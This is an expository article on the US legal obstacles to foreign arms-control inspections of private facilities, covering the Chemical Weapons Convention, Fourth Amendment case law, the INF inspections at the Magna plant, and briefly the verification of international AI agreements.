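# United States legal and ratification obstacles to foreign inspection of private facilities

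## Treaty inspections and the American rules they meet

In arms control, an on-site inspection is a visit by outside officials to check that a state is keeping a treaty promise. A government that has joined the treaty can admit inspectors to its own army depots, but it needs legal power to make the owner of a private factory let them in. In the United States, that power is constrained by the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, the two-thirds Senate vote required for consent to a treaty, and the terms of the statute Congress passes to implement it.

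The fullest American precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons and provides for inspection of military and civilian sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, administers the treaty.

### What the CWC bans, and why inspectors visit civilian plants

Article I of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* (OPCW, official text) bars member states from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and from helping anyone else to do so. It also requires them to destroy the weapons and weapons factories they already have. Earlier treaties were weaker. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations noted in *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996) that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited use in war but did not limit production or possession, and that many countries, including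 the United States, reserved a right to retaliate in kind. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 outlawed possession but included no means of verification.

The CWC defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose. A "toxic chemical" is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, which includes many ordinary industrial chemicals. Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose (industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack, law enforcement and a few others) and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. An inspector can't tell the intended use from the chemical alone, and has to compare the amounts, records and pipework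 with what the owner claims to be doing.

The inspections extend to commercial plants because a treaty that covered only arsenals would leave a government free to make the same chemical agents in a pesticide plant. The committee described the industrial inspections as a way to allow legitimate production while guarding against secret weapons production.

The negotiators sorted chemicals into three lists, called Schedules, to decide which plants deserve attention. The lists include precursors, which are chemicals that react to form a toxic one. The negotiators also added a residual class of "discrete organic chemicals", which covers carbon compounds other than carbon's oxides and sulfides and the metal carbonates. The table gives the main criteria for each group and the yearly quantity above which a plant site is open to routine inspection.

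| Group | Main criteria | Examples | What opens a site to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Past use as a weapon, or close kinship to one; little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Specified facilities, with systematic inspection and on-site instruments |
| Schedule 2 | Significant risk; no large-scale commercial production | BZ (an incapacitating agent), thiodiglycol (a mustard gas precursor) | More than 10 kg of BZ, 1 tonne of the other listed toxic chemicals, or 10 tonnes of a listed precursor |
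| Schedule 3 | Past use as a weapon or other risk; possible large-scale commercial production | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Production of more than 200 tonnes |
| Other discrete organic chemicals | On no Schedule | Most products of organic synthesis | Production of more than 200 tonnes |

A further rule for the last group covers compounds containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements that recur in the scheduled agents. A site must report any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of one such compound, and the plant becomes open to inspection above 200 tonnes. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives fall outside the group. The United Nations describes these other facilities as capable of manufacturing chemical weapons or related materials. Most are included only because of that capability, so a company can be covered even if it makes no scheduled chemicals.

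### Routine inspection, challenge inspection and managed access

The OPCW's Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors. They are international officers and may not take instructions from any government, including their own. Each member state names a National Authority to deal with the OPCW. Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the State Department is the American National Authority.

A declared facility must report its activities under the treaty and is therefore open to routine inspections, which are periodic and require no suspicion of wrongdoing. Inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. They may follow the feed lines to the reaction vessels, examine control equipment and waste handling, and take samples. The obligation to provide access to records is firmer at Schedule 2 plants. At other plants, the inspectors and the host government must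 first agree that access would help.

The Technical Secretariat gives the host government at least 48 hours' notice before a team reaches a Schedule 2 site, and the inspection may last up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites, the notice is 120 hours and the limit is 24 hours. No site in these three groups receives more than two routine inspections a year under the rules for its group. Each country also has a combined annual ceiling for Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites, set at three inspections plus 5 per cent of the declared sites, or 20 inspections, whichever is lower. The ceiling is therefore 20 for any country with 340 or more such sites.

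The American Chemical Society calls routine inspections "cooperative events". Between April 1997 and June 2014, OPCW inspectors visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that member states had declared. According to the United Nations, the OPCW had carried out 4,007 industrial inspections in more than 80 countries by September 2019 and was conducting about 241 a year.

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not, requested by another member state that suspects a violation. In principle, the site could be a warehouse whose owner has never handled a scheduled chemical. The requesting state must set out its concern and the information behind it. The host government may get as little as 12 hours' warning before the inspection team arrives in the country. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, can stop the inspection if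 three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the CWC. Otherwise, the host must allow the inspection.

Managed access makes inspections less intrusive through negotiated limits on what inspectors see, meant to protect secrets while still answering the compliance question. The OPCW text lists examples: the host may remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment, log off computers, restrict sample analysis to the presence or absence of scheduled chemicals, or let the inspectors pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. A government that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by some other means.

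### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against "unreasonable searches and seizures". It also requires a warrant to be based on "probable cause" and to describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. Courts have extended the protection to business premises.

A search is, roughly, an official intrusion into a place or information that a person may reasonably expect to keep private. Walking through the closed areas of a factory to examine its process equipment would normally be one. A seizure of property is official interference with someone's possession of it, and taking away a sample or a logbook can be one. Probable cause ordinarily means a reasonable belief, based on facts, that evidence of a crime will be found in a particular place.

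A warrant is a judge's advance permission for a search or inspection, and two kinds matter here. A criminal search warrant requires probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime will be found in the place it describes. An administrative warrant authorizes a regulatory inspection, such as a safety check. A judge can issue one without evidence of a crime if satisfied that officials chose the site by reasonable and neutral standards. Confusingly, courts also call this second test "probable cause", although the official may have no reason to think that the owner did anything wrong.

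Routine inspections fit the administrative warrant fairly well. The sites are on a list, the thresholds are public, and the Technical Secretariat selects Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants by a weighted random draw. Challenge inspections fit less well because they begin with an accusation against one site, so there is no neutral selection plan to show a judge. The accusing government's evidence may also fall well short of probable cause or come from intelligence it would rather not disclose.

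### How a treaty becomes American law

The President negotiates and signs treaties, but signature alone does not bind the United States to carry out their terms. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in Paris on January 13, 1993, and the President sent it to the Senate on November 23 of that year.

The Senate must then give its advice and consent, which requires a two-thirds vote of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can defeat a treaty. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations first examines the text and drafts a resolution for the full Senate. The resolution can include conditions, which are requirements the Senate attaches to its consent and declares binding on the President. In September 1996, the committee recommended consent to the CWC subject to 7 conditions and 11 declarations.

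A condition of this kind applies to the President under domestic law, while a reservation changes a joining state's obligations to the other members of a treaty. The CWC prohibits reservations to its articles and allows reservations to its annexes only if they are compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Senators who wanted to restrain inspectors therefore had good reason to use conditions and the later statute, which is also domestic law.

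The President ratifies a treaty after the Senate consents to it, though people often say that the Senate ratifies it. The United States completed its ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by depositing a formal document with the Secretary-General of the United Nations.

The last stage is an implementing statute, which both houses of Congress pass by ordinary majorities. Article VII of the CWC calls for one because each member must make it a crime for its citizens and companies to do what the treaty prohibits states from doing. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 (the 1998 Act) that October, about eighteen months after ratification. An executive order of June 1999 directed the State and Commerce Departments to write the detailed regulations.

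### Why a promise of access does not open the door

For those eighteen months the United States had an international duty to admit inspectors to private plants but no federal statute to make owners comply. Under Article VI, "each State Party shall grant to the inspectors access to facilities", so the duty falls on the government. A chemical company is not a party to the treaty and has made no promise to the OPCW.

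The Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but American courts apply a treaty directly only if it is self-executing, meaning that it operates as domestic law without further legislation. The CWC is not self-executing, because its members undertake to adopt the necessary measures in accordance with their own constitutional processes, which leaves the job to Congress. Ratification alone therefore does not bind the company. OPCW inspectors enjoy the personal inviolability of diplomats, which protects them from arrest but does not give them a right to enter a private factory.

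Legislation fills that gap, but inspections must still comply with the Constitution, which ranks above both treaties and statutes. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a case about courts-martial of American civilians overseas, a plurality of the Supreme Court wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress or the President from constitutional limits. Even if Congress had copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's access provisions word for word into federal law, a plant owner could still have argued in court that a particular inspection was an unreasonable search.

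The CWC's negotiators knew that some members' constitutions limit searches. In a challenge inspection, the host government must allow the greatest degree of access it can, but the OPCW text lets it take account of constitutional obligations on "proprietary rights or searches and seizures". It may not use that clause to hide a violation. Congress added a requirement in the U.S. Code that the National Authority authorize any CWC inspection in the United States before it takes place.

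### Why the question has returned

Proposals to limit or pause the training of the most capable AI models have revived the question of foreign inspection. They face the same difficulty as a chemical weapons ban, because the equipment that could be used to break the rules also has ordinary commercial uses and sits in data centers, many of them privately owned. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers how states might detect unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs, such as runs that use more computation than an agreement allows. Some of the methods, such as satellite imagery, need no permission from the country under suspicion. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers do need permission, and according to the paper, even an inspector inside the building would probably need chips that log their own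 activity to detect a forbidden training run. No international agreement providing for such inspections is known to exist, so any account of how American law would treat them has to rely on the Constitution and on precedents such as the CWC.

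## Before 1990: how the Fourth Amendment came to cover business inspections

American lawyers began studying the legal obstacles to foreign inspection thirty years before any foreign inspector had the right to monitor a private American plant. Louis Henkin, a law professor who had spent ten years in the State Department, wrote a book on the subject, *Arms Control and Inspection in American Law* (1958), and returned to it in a law journal article, *Arms Inspection and the Constitution* (1960). Because he had no treaty to analyze, he invented one. According to *Henkin*, Stein's (1961) review of the book, the imaginary treaty limited certain weapons, materials and activities, and let international inspectors check compliance by any known method, including aerial observation, seismic devices and physical entry.

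### What a treaty can and cannot authorize

Henkin had little doubt that the United States could agree to such limits. He considered and rejected the objections that an arms control treaty would infringe on the President's role as commander in chief, Congress's power to maintain armies, the rights of the states, or individual rights to bear arms and hold property. The country had already limited the size of its navy by agreement and disarmed vessels on the Great Lakes. Congress could also pass a conflicting statute later, so no such treaty could be irrevocable in domestic law.

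His analysis drew on *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court's broadest reading of the treaty power. In 1913 Congress had passed a statute to protect migratory birds, and two federal district courts struck it down because they thought the matter belonged to the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new bird statute to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing the new statute. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that if the treaty was valid, so was the statute, even if Congress could not have passed it without the treaty. He added that the treaty did not violate any express prohibition in the Constitution.

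The decision alarmed people who feared government by treaty, and in the 1950s Senator John Bricker of Ohio led several attempts to amend the Constitution in response. *Reid v. Covert* (1957) calmed some of that fear. A court-martial without a jury had convicted Clarice Covert, a civilian, of murdering her husband, an Air Force sergeant, at an air base in England. The government defended the trial partly by citing an agreement with Britain that let American military courts try service members' dependents. Justice Hugo Black answered that if an international agreement could set aside the right to a jury, the President and the Senate could in effect amend the Constitution by treaty, without following its amendment procedure.

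Black also explained that the bird case came out differently because Missouri had complained about the division of power between the states and the national government, and the states had given the treaty power to the national government. Covert was challenging something that no American government may do to a person. Under an inspection treaty, then, a plant owner can't win by arguing that local factories are the states' business, but can still win by arguing that the search is unreasonable.

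Only four justices signed Black's opinion. Two others agreed that Covert should go free, but on the narrower ground that hers was a capital case in peacetime. The principle has nonetheless become the accepted view. *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution*, a 1991 article by the arms control analyst Carnahan, quotes the leading summary of American foreign relations law, which states as a flat rule that no international agreement may violate the Constitution's limits on government.

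According to Stein, Henkin concluded that direct inspection of private enterprises was largely constitutional. He thought that entering a home without a warrant might require a constitutional amendment, but that a treaty could work without such entry. He expected Congress to regulate plants much as it already regulated other industries, placing no greater burden on citizens than federal controls on narcotics, liquor, firearms or filled milk (skimmed milk with added vegetable fat, a product Congress had banned from interstate trade).

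Henkin also preferred that the United States answer to the international body and regulate its own citizens, because direct international regulation of Americans would present the courts with new and difficult questions about delegating government authority to foreigners. The CWC later roughly followed this approach, with its National Authorities and its requirement that each member pass domestic legislation.

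When Henkin's book appeared, the Supreme Court had not yet ruled on whether officials need a warrant for routine inspections. In 1959 it ruled five to four that they do not, in *Frank v. Maryland*, a case about a health inspector and a private house. A year later the justices split equally on the same question.

### *Camara* and *See*: a warrant on easier terms

The U.S. Supreme Court's majority changed sides in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). In November 1963, a San Francisco inspector on a routine annual visit to an apartment building learned from the manager that Roland Camara, who leased the ground floor, was living in the back of it, which the building's permit apparently did not allow. Camara refused to let the inspector in without a warrant. He refused again two days later, and a third time when two inspectors told him the housing code required him to admit them. The city criminally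 charged him with refusing a lawful inspection.

Justice Byron White, writing for six justices, held that the city could not punish him for refusing a warrantless inspection. The *Frank* majority had treated safety inspections as peripheral to the Fourth Amendment because the inspector was not looking for evidence of a crime. White found it odd that a citizen would have full protection only when suspected of a crime. He added that an occupant facing an inspector without a warrant can't tell whether the law requires the inspection, how far the inspector may go, or whether the inspector has any authority. Under San Francisco's system, the only way to find out was to refuse and risk a conviction.

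Camara also argued that a judge should issue a warrant only on probable cause to believe that his own apartment violated the code. The Court disagreed, and the administrative warrant comes from this part of the opinion. White reasoned that probable cause tests whether a search is reasonable, which depends on weighing the need for the search against the intrusion. Police looking for stolen goods don't need to search a whole city, so they must show why the goods are likely to be in a particular house. A housing department is trying to bring every building up to a minimum standard, and the experts agreed that this required periodic inspection of all buildings. A judge may therefore issue a warrant if the dwelling meets the department's reasonable standards for inspecting an area, such as the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the neighborhood.

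The Court found such inspections reasonable because the public and the courts had long accepted them, no other method would work as well, and they were neither personal nor aimed at finding evidence of crime, so they intruded relatively little. The last reason hardly applies to a challenge inspection, which is aimed at one suspect.

In the companion case, *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the warrant rule to business premises. A fire inspector on a routine citywide canvass had asked to enter Norman See's locked commercial warehouse. See refused, and a court gave him a suspended fine of $100. The city's ordinance exempted the interiors of dwellings, and Washington's highest court had reasoned that businesses deserve less protection. The justices saw no reason to relax the warrant rule for a warehouse. They compared the inspection with an administrative subpoena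 for company records. An agency that wants documents must specify them, keep its demand within reasonable limits, and let the company go to court before it suffers any penalty. The justices thought it would be strange if an agency needed less authority to enter a company's building than to demand its papers.

The holding covers only the parts of a business that are closed to the public. White said that officials might reasonably inspect businesses in many more situations than they could inspect homes. He did not question licensing programs that require an inspection before a company opens or sells a product. In a footnote, he left open whether inspectors could get a warrant in advance where surprise mattered, although he had said in *Camara* that they should normally wait until someone refused entry.

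Justice Tom Clark's dissent covered both cases. He complained that judges would rubber-stamp these "paper warrants", which would degrade the Fourth Amendment without protecting anybody. He also doubted that owners would keep cooperating. In San Francisco, where the ordinance required entry, inspectors met fewer than ten refusals in a year. In Portland, Oregon, where home inspection was voluntary, occupants turned inspectors away in 2,540 of 16,171 calls, or about one in six. Portland's figures cover householders, not companies, so they are a poor guide to how a chemical firm would behave. But they suggest that a government can't assume consent once people know they may refuse.

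### Liquor dealers, gun dealers and a plumbing firm

Three years later the Court began to mark out an exception. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), federal agents visited a New York caterer that held a liquor license and that they suspected of refilling liquor bottles. The company's president refused to open a locked storeroom, so the agents broke the lock and seized the bottles. Colonnade won on the narrow ground that Congress had set a fine for refusing an inspection but had not authorized agents to break in. The Court also said that Congress has broad power over inspections of the liquor trade, which governments had supervised closely since before independence.

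The U.S. Supreme Court also allowed warrantless inspections of licensed gun dealers in *United States v. Biswell* (1972). A federal agent asked to see the locked gun storeroom of a New Mexico pawnbroker licensed to sell sporting weapons. The dealer asked for a warrant. The agent showed him the section of the Gun Control Act of 1968 that authorized the inspection, the dealer let him in, and the agent found two sawed-off rifles. The Court upheld the search for three reasons: firearms control was an urgent federal interest, inspections had to be frequent and unannounced to deter violations, and a dealer who enters such a closely regulated trade and accepts a federal license knows that inspectors will come. Federal gun control was only a few decades old, so the decision rested less on tradition than *Colonnade* had.

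The closely regulated business exception could have removed the warrant requirement for almost all business inspections, since by the 1970s the federal government regulated almost every employer in some way. *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) prevented this. The Occupational Safety and Health Act let inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enter nearly any workplace without a warrant. In 1975, an OSHA inspector asked to see the working area of an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, turned the inspector away because he had no warrant. The Secretary of Labor then obtained a court order for entry, but Barlow refused to comply and sued.

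The Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (1978) explains why the government's defense of the statute failed. The Secretary argued that businesses like Barlow's fell within the closely regulated business exception. White, again writing for the majority, confined the exception to trades such as liquor and firearms, which have been supervised so long and so closely that an owner can't reasonably expect privacy. A plumbing business does not fall within the exception merely because it hires employees. The Secretary also argued that Congress had judged these inspections reasonable, but White replied that the courts still had to weigh that judgment against the Fourth Amendment.

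The Secretary's more practical objection was that seeking a warrant would give an employer time to hide hazards. White answered that the agency could ask for a warrant *ex parte*, meaning without telling the owner, before the first visit. He also expected most businesses to consent to inspection. The Environmental Law Reporter was less sure, because some in industry were already talking of routinely demanding warrants.

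After *Barlow's*, the requirements for an administrative warrant were settled. An official must show a judge that a statute authorizes the inspection, that the agency has a general plan for choosing sites based on neutral criteria, and that it chose this site by following the plan. The criteria can be the number of employees in an industry, the time since the last visit or, as Carnahan points out, a random draw. The owner can then read in the warrant what the inspectors may look at and why.

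The agency may rely on specific evidence of an existing violation at the site instead of a neutral plan, but such evidence is often hard to get. A challenge inspection does not follow a neutral plan, so it would probably need such evidence.

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by two colleagues, could not see what a warrant added, because the statute already required inspectors to show credentials, come at reasonable times, follow a neutral plan and keep to the working areas.

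Several environmental statutes of the time punished owners who refused entry, in some cases with fines of up to $25,000. The Environmental Law Reporter reasoned that these penalties were invalid when applied to an owner who refused an inspector who had no warrant, because the government can't fine someone for exercising a constitutional right to ask for one. A legislature that wants to compel inspections under a treaty has to account for the same limit when it drafts penalties.

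### *Dewey*, *Burger* and inspection without a warrant

The Environmental Law Reporter listed the mine safety statute among the laws that *Barlow's* put at risk, and said it would be difficult to distinguish any of them from the one the Court had just struck down. Within three years, the Court distinguished the mine safety statute in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). A federal inspector had returned to a Wisconsin stone quarry to see whether the company had corrected 25 earlier safety violations. After about an hour, the company's president, Douglas Dewey, stopped him and demanded a warrant. The Court ruled for the government, eight to one.

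Justice Thurgood Marshall's majority opinion relied on the details of the mining statute. The statute required at least four inspections a year of every underground mine and two of every surface mine, so operators knew that inspectors would come and roughly how often. It applied to one notoriously dangerous industry, while the OSHA statute covered nearly every business. It also set standards that mines had to meet. If an owner refused entry, inspectors could not force their way in. The Secretary had to seek a court order, and the owner could raise any special privacy concern in court. Marshall concluded that the statute already gave operators the assurance a warrant would have provided.

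He also made the exception depend less on history. Quarries had been closely regulated for much less time than liquor had. If only the age of the regulation counted, he wrote, a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never be inspected without a warrant, however carefully Congress drafted the program. Congress can therefore bring a new industry within the exception by regulating it closely, at least where the danger is serious and the statute is specific.

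In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court turned these decisions into a test. Joseph Burger ran a junkyard in Brooklyn where he took cars apart and sold the parts. State law required such a business to hold a license, keep a record of its vehicles and parts, and show both to the police during business hours. In 1982, five officers asked to see Burger's license and record, and he said he had neither. The officers searched the yard without a warrant, checked serial numbers and found stolen vehicles and parts. New York's highest court threw out the evidence, reasoning that the statute was a pretext for catching criminals.

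The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling, six to three. Justice Harry Blackmun first found that dismantling cars was a closely regulated business, given the licenses, the records, the penalties and the long history of rules for junk dealers. In a business of that kind, he held, an inspection without a warrant is reasonable if it meets three conditions:

1. The government has a substantial interest behind the regulatory scheme. In *Burger* this was the fight against car theft.
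2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to further the scheme. Stolen parts move through a junkyard quickly, so the police needed to come often and unannounced.
3. The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must tell the owner that the search has a legal basis and a defined scope, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion as to time, place and scope.

Most of the drafting work goes into meeting the third condition. When no judge reviews an inspection beforehand, the statute itself must give the owner the same information a warrant would and place similar limits on the inspector. New York's law did this fairly loosely, by limiting searches to business hours, to this one trade, and to the records, vehicles and parts on the premises. Blackmun also held that a state may address the same problem through both regulation and criminal law. An inspection is not invalid just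 because police officers conduct it or find evidence of a crime.

Justice William Brennan's dissent is persuasive on the threshold question of whether the trade was closely regulated. New York required registration, a fee and a set of records, roughly what governments require of many businesses. Brennan objected that if those requirements made a trade closely regulated, few trades would fall outside the exception. The Court became more cautious about extending the exception in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a case about hotel registers.

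### Koplow, Tanzman and the inspector's nationality

By 1988 the INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had given inspectors more intrusive powers than any earlier arms agreement, and two law review articles that year applied the case law to arms control. In *Arms Control Inspection*, Koplow (1988) reviewed the existing treaties and then tested possible verification procedures against the Fourth Amendment. He found that the United States could carry out many of the procedures as they stood, would need some kind of warrant for others, and could not carry out the rest. He wanted the government to let the Fourth Amendment shape what American negotiators asked for, since under a reciprocal treaty American owners would face the same inspections the negotiators demanded of the Soviet Union.

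Edward Tanzman's article in the *Yale Journal of International Law*, *Constitutionality of Warrantless On-Site Arms Control Inspections in the United States*, had a narrower subject than Koplow's. Koplow sorted procedures by what the Constitution would require of them, while Tanzman examined the doctrines that might let inspectors in without a warrant. Carnahan cites Tanzman on the closely regulated business exception and on a possible exception for foreign affairs. He also cites Tanzman and another commentator, Connolly, for proposals that federal contractors consent to inspections in advance and that Congress limit the courts' power to hear challenges. The two articles therefore differ on how far a treaty regime can rely on exceptions to the warrant rule.

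The exceptions are narrow. Tanzman and Connolly differed over whether the chemical industry already counted as closely regulated. Congress could perhaps make it so by setting up a licensing regime, as Carnahan suggested and *Dewey* seems to allow. But *Barlow's* ties the exception to a particular industry, and a challenge inspection can in theory reach any building or vehicle in the country. Carnahan concluded that a power to search without a warrant could not extend that far. The foreign affairs exception is even weaker. It rests on rulings that let the government wiretap foreign agents without a warrant, which courts usually justified on the ground that foreign governments and their agents lack the constitutional rights that an American factory owner plainly has.

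Tanzman was also the first to see what *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986) meant for chemical inspections. The Court held that Environmental Protection Agency officials did not conduct a search when they observed an open industrial complex from an aircraft. It also remarked that Dow had a reasonable expectation of privacy inside its covered buildings. The remark was not necessary to the result, but it makes it hard to argue that a chemical company has given up its Fourth Amendment rights by working in a heavily regulated field. A later study that Tanzman helped write for the Defense Nuclear Agency reached conclusions fairly close to Koplow's. It found that federal legislation could make most of the draft CWC's inspections constitutional, but that the United States might do well to change its negotiating position in some instances.

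Koplow's article also considered whether the Fourth Amendment, which restrains American government, would apply to inspectors who were Soviet officers or international civil servants. None of the Supreme Court cases had addressed this question. Koplow thought the inspectors' status made little practical difference. If American officials accompanied or assisted them, the foreign inspectors would "stand precisely in the shoes of United States officials" and face the same limits.

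Carnahan disagreed. In his view, an arms control inspection is a foreign search that the United States has merely agreed to tolerate. He pointed out that American courts regularly admit evidence that foreign police seized abroad by methods the Fourth Amendment would forbid at home. Courts exclude it only if the methods shock the conscience, if the search was a joint venture with American officers, or if the foreign police were acting as American agents. The presence of an FBI agent at the scene has not been enough to exclude the evidence. He also noted that the United States may extradite its citizens to countries whose trials fall short of American standards, and may hold prisoners under foreign sentences.

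The analogy fails when an owner refuses entry. In Carnahan's search cases, foreign police acted abroad under their own country's law. The OPCW has no authority of its own to enter a plant in Ohio. Only an American statute and an American court can make the owner admit inspectors, and an owner who still refuses will face an American penalty. That looks like the kind of government action that *Camara* and *See* restrained. Carnahan himself conceded that foreign inspectors could not roam the country at will and needed a firm basis in American statute law before entering private property.

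For that reason Carnahan also proposed an administrative warrant. A federal magistrate would issue it once the Secretary of State, or the head of the government's arms control agency, certified that a foreign government or international body had asked for the inspection, that the treaty authorized it, that the United States had not instigated it, and that American officials were there only to ensure it was done efficiently and lawfully. He argued that such a warrant would easily satisfy *Barlow's*, because the decision to inspect would come from foreigners outside American control, the most neutral source possible.

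This works better for routine inspections than for challenge inspections. *Barlow's* requires neutrality in choosing among businesses, so that no official can single out an owner on a whim. A foreign government that accuses one company is independent of Washington but hardly neutral about the company. The certification would show that American officials had not picked the target, but it would not show whether there was any good reason to pick it. The Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996) later defended the CWC's inspections to a Senate subcommittee without needing Carnahan's foreign-search theory, on the grounds that inspectors would have consent or a warrant except in an emergency.

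### The missile plant at Magna

Soviet inspectors moved to Utah while legal scholars were still arguing in the law reviews. The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, required both countries to destroy their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. It also introduced continuous portal monitoring, in which inspectors live near a plant and check what comes out of its gate. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) records that each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant around the clock. When the first resident group of 22 arrived in the summer of 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Head Home After Viewing Missile Facilities* reported that inspectors could stay for up to 13 years.

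The American site was Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, west of Salt Lake City. According to *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an account on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website, the plant made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile from 1982 until June 1987 and became the only American defense plant ever to come under continuous Soviet inspection. The Americans wanted to monitor the Soviet plant at Votkinsk because it assembled a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. The United States made no similar missile, so the treaty instead gave the Soviets access to an agreed former production plant in return, according to the FAS account.

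Hercules was a private corporation, and the plant was still operating when the inspectors came. Between 400 and 500 vehicles passed through the monitored area each week. The company and the government built a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around the 185-acre site, with a single road for any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage. According to FAS, the Soviet inspectors could watch every vehicle that left, inspect those with large enough cargo, and patrol the fence. They used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether a load exceeded 3.68 meters in length and 1.02 meters in diameter, the size of the Pershing II's first stage. American escorts accompanied them throughout.

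Almost everything about the site made it an easy legal case. The inspectors worked at the gate and the fence and had no need to enter the production buildings, where an owner's claim to privacy is strongest. The two governments had agreed on the plant by name, so no official had any discretion about whom to visit. The plant had been making motors for one of the government's nuclear missiles, under military security rules that already limited its privacy. Above all, Hercules cooperated, and a search with the owner's proper consent needs no warrant. A company that depends on defense contracts has strong reasons to consent, and the government can require consent in the next contract if necessary.

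Even so, every employee went through training on the treaty and on security. According to FAS, the company's cooperation came after a difficult start. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who ran the new On-Site Inspection Agency, praised that cooperation and called the preceding five months "hectic". The owner was willing, there was only one gate to watch, and an inspector could identify the banned object with a tape measure. A firm that sells solvents or pesticides to private customers has no defense contract to protect, and after *See* it could lawfully refuse inspectors entry until they got a warrant.

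## 1984 to 1996: the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection terms and the dispute over their constitutionality

In April 1984, Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft of a chemical weapons treaty to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The draft proposed very broad challenge inspections, later known as "anytime, anywhere" inspections. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a critical 1998 law journal article, Ronald Rotunda quotes Bush's explanation that chemical weapons plants are hard to distinguish from plants that serve industry. He also quotes the American representative's assurance in July 1984 that the country's private chemical industry was "fully subject to the inspection provisions". American negotiators were offering access to private plants four years before Koplow and Tanzman published their Fourth Amendment analyses.

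### The American retreat of 1991

By the summer of 1991 the United States wanted inspectors to have much less access. It proposed terms for challenge inspections of undeclared sites in a July paper and of declared sites in an August paper. Under the July paper, a government would have up to 168 hours (a week) after learning which site inspectors wanted to see to let them inside the perimeter. It would then have to give them the greatest degree of access that its "proprietary rights, legal obligations and national security" allowed. It could cover equipment and restrict the analysis of samples. In some cases it could offer a view from the air or from a raised platform, or install chemical sensors, instead of letting the team walk through.

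Constitutional worries account for part of this change. The fullest evidence is *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (Stockton 1992), a study for the Defense Nuclear Agency that Tanzman helped write. The study interpreted "legal obligations" to mean the Constitution, and government sources confirmed that reading. Under that reading, if an inspection would violate the Bill of Rights, the United States could refuse it without breaking the treaty.

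The other two grounds, military and commercial secrecy, had separate origins. The federal government wanted to keep inspectors away from the sensitive parts of a weapons laboratory to protect military secrets, which Stockton describes as a significant issue throughout the negotiations. The Constitution can't explain this, because the government has no Fourth Amendment rights in its own buildings. Chemical companies were worried about commercial secrets. The record does not show which of the three concerns mattered most.

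Managed access satisfied all of them and remained in the final text. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996), a Federalist Society article by a government arms control lawyer under the pseudonym John Adams, says that Western governments also demanded and received a provision letting a government, in limited circumstances, use documents to show that a suspect site complied instead of admitting inspectors. In Adams's account, developing countries wanted free trade in peaceful chemicals and production technology in return for their consent.

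### What the 1991 study wanted to change

The study examined the August 1991 draft of the treaty and grouped the constitutional problems by how they could be fixed. It favored changing the treaty only where an act of Congress could not solve the problem.

The constitutional problems with routine inspections of Schedule 1 and 2 plants looked manageable. Congress could register the plants, require them to keep records and bring them within the closely regulated business exception. But the *Burger* test also requires limits on the inspectors, and those had to come from the treaty, which governed what inspectors did. Stockton found that the draft did not say how often a plant should expect a visit, and that it let inspectors read any records "they deem relevant", which left the scope of the search to the inspectors.

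The study called challenge inspections, which are prompted by suspicion and follow no schedule, the most difficult constitutional problem. For undeclared sites it recommended administrative warrants, because under the July paper a judge's refusal would not put the United States in breach. Declared sites were harder because the August paper had no "legal obligations" clause, so a judge's refusal would put the country in breach. The study's options were to extend the closely regulated business exception as far as courts would allow, to make consent to inspection a condition of a federal license to hold scheduled chemicals, or to add the missing clause to the treaty. It expressed doubt that courts would accept either of the first two.

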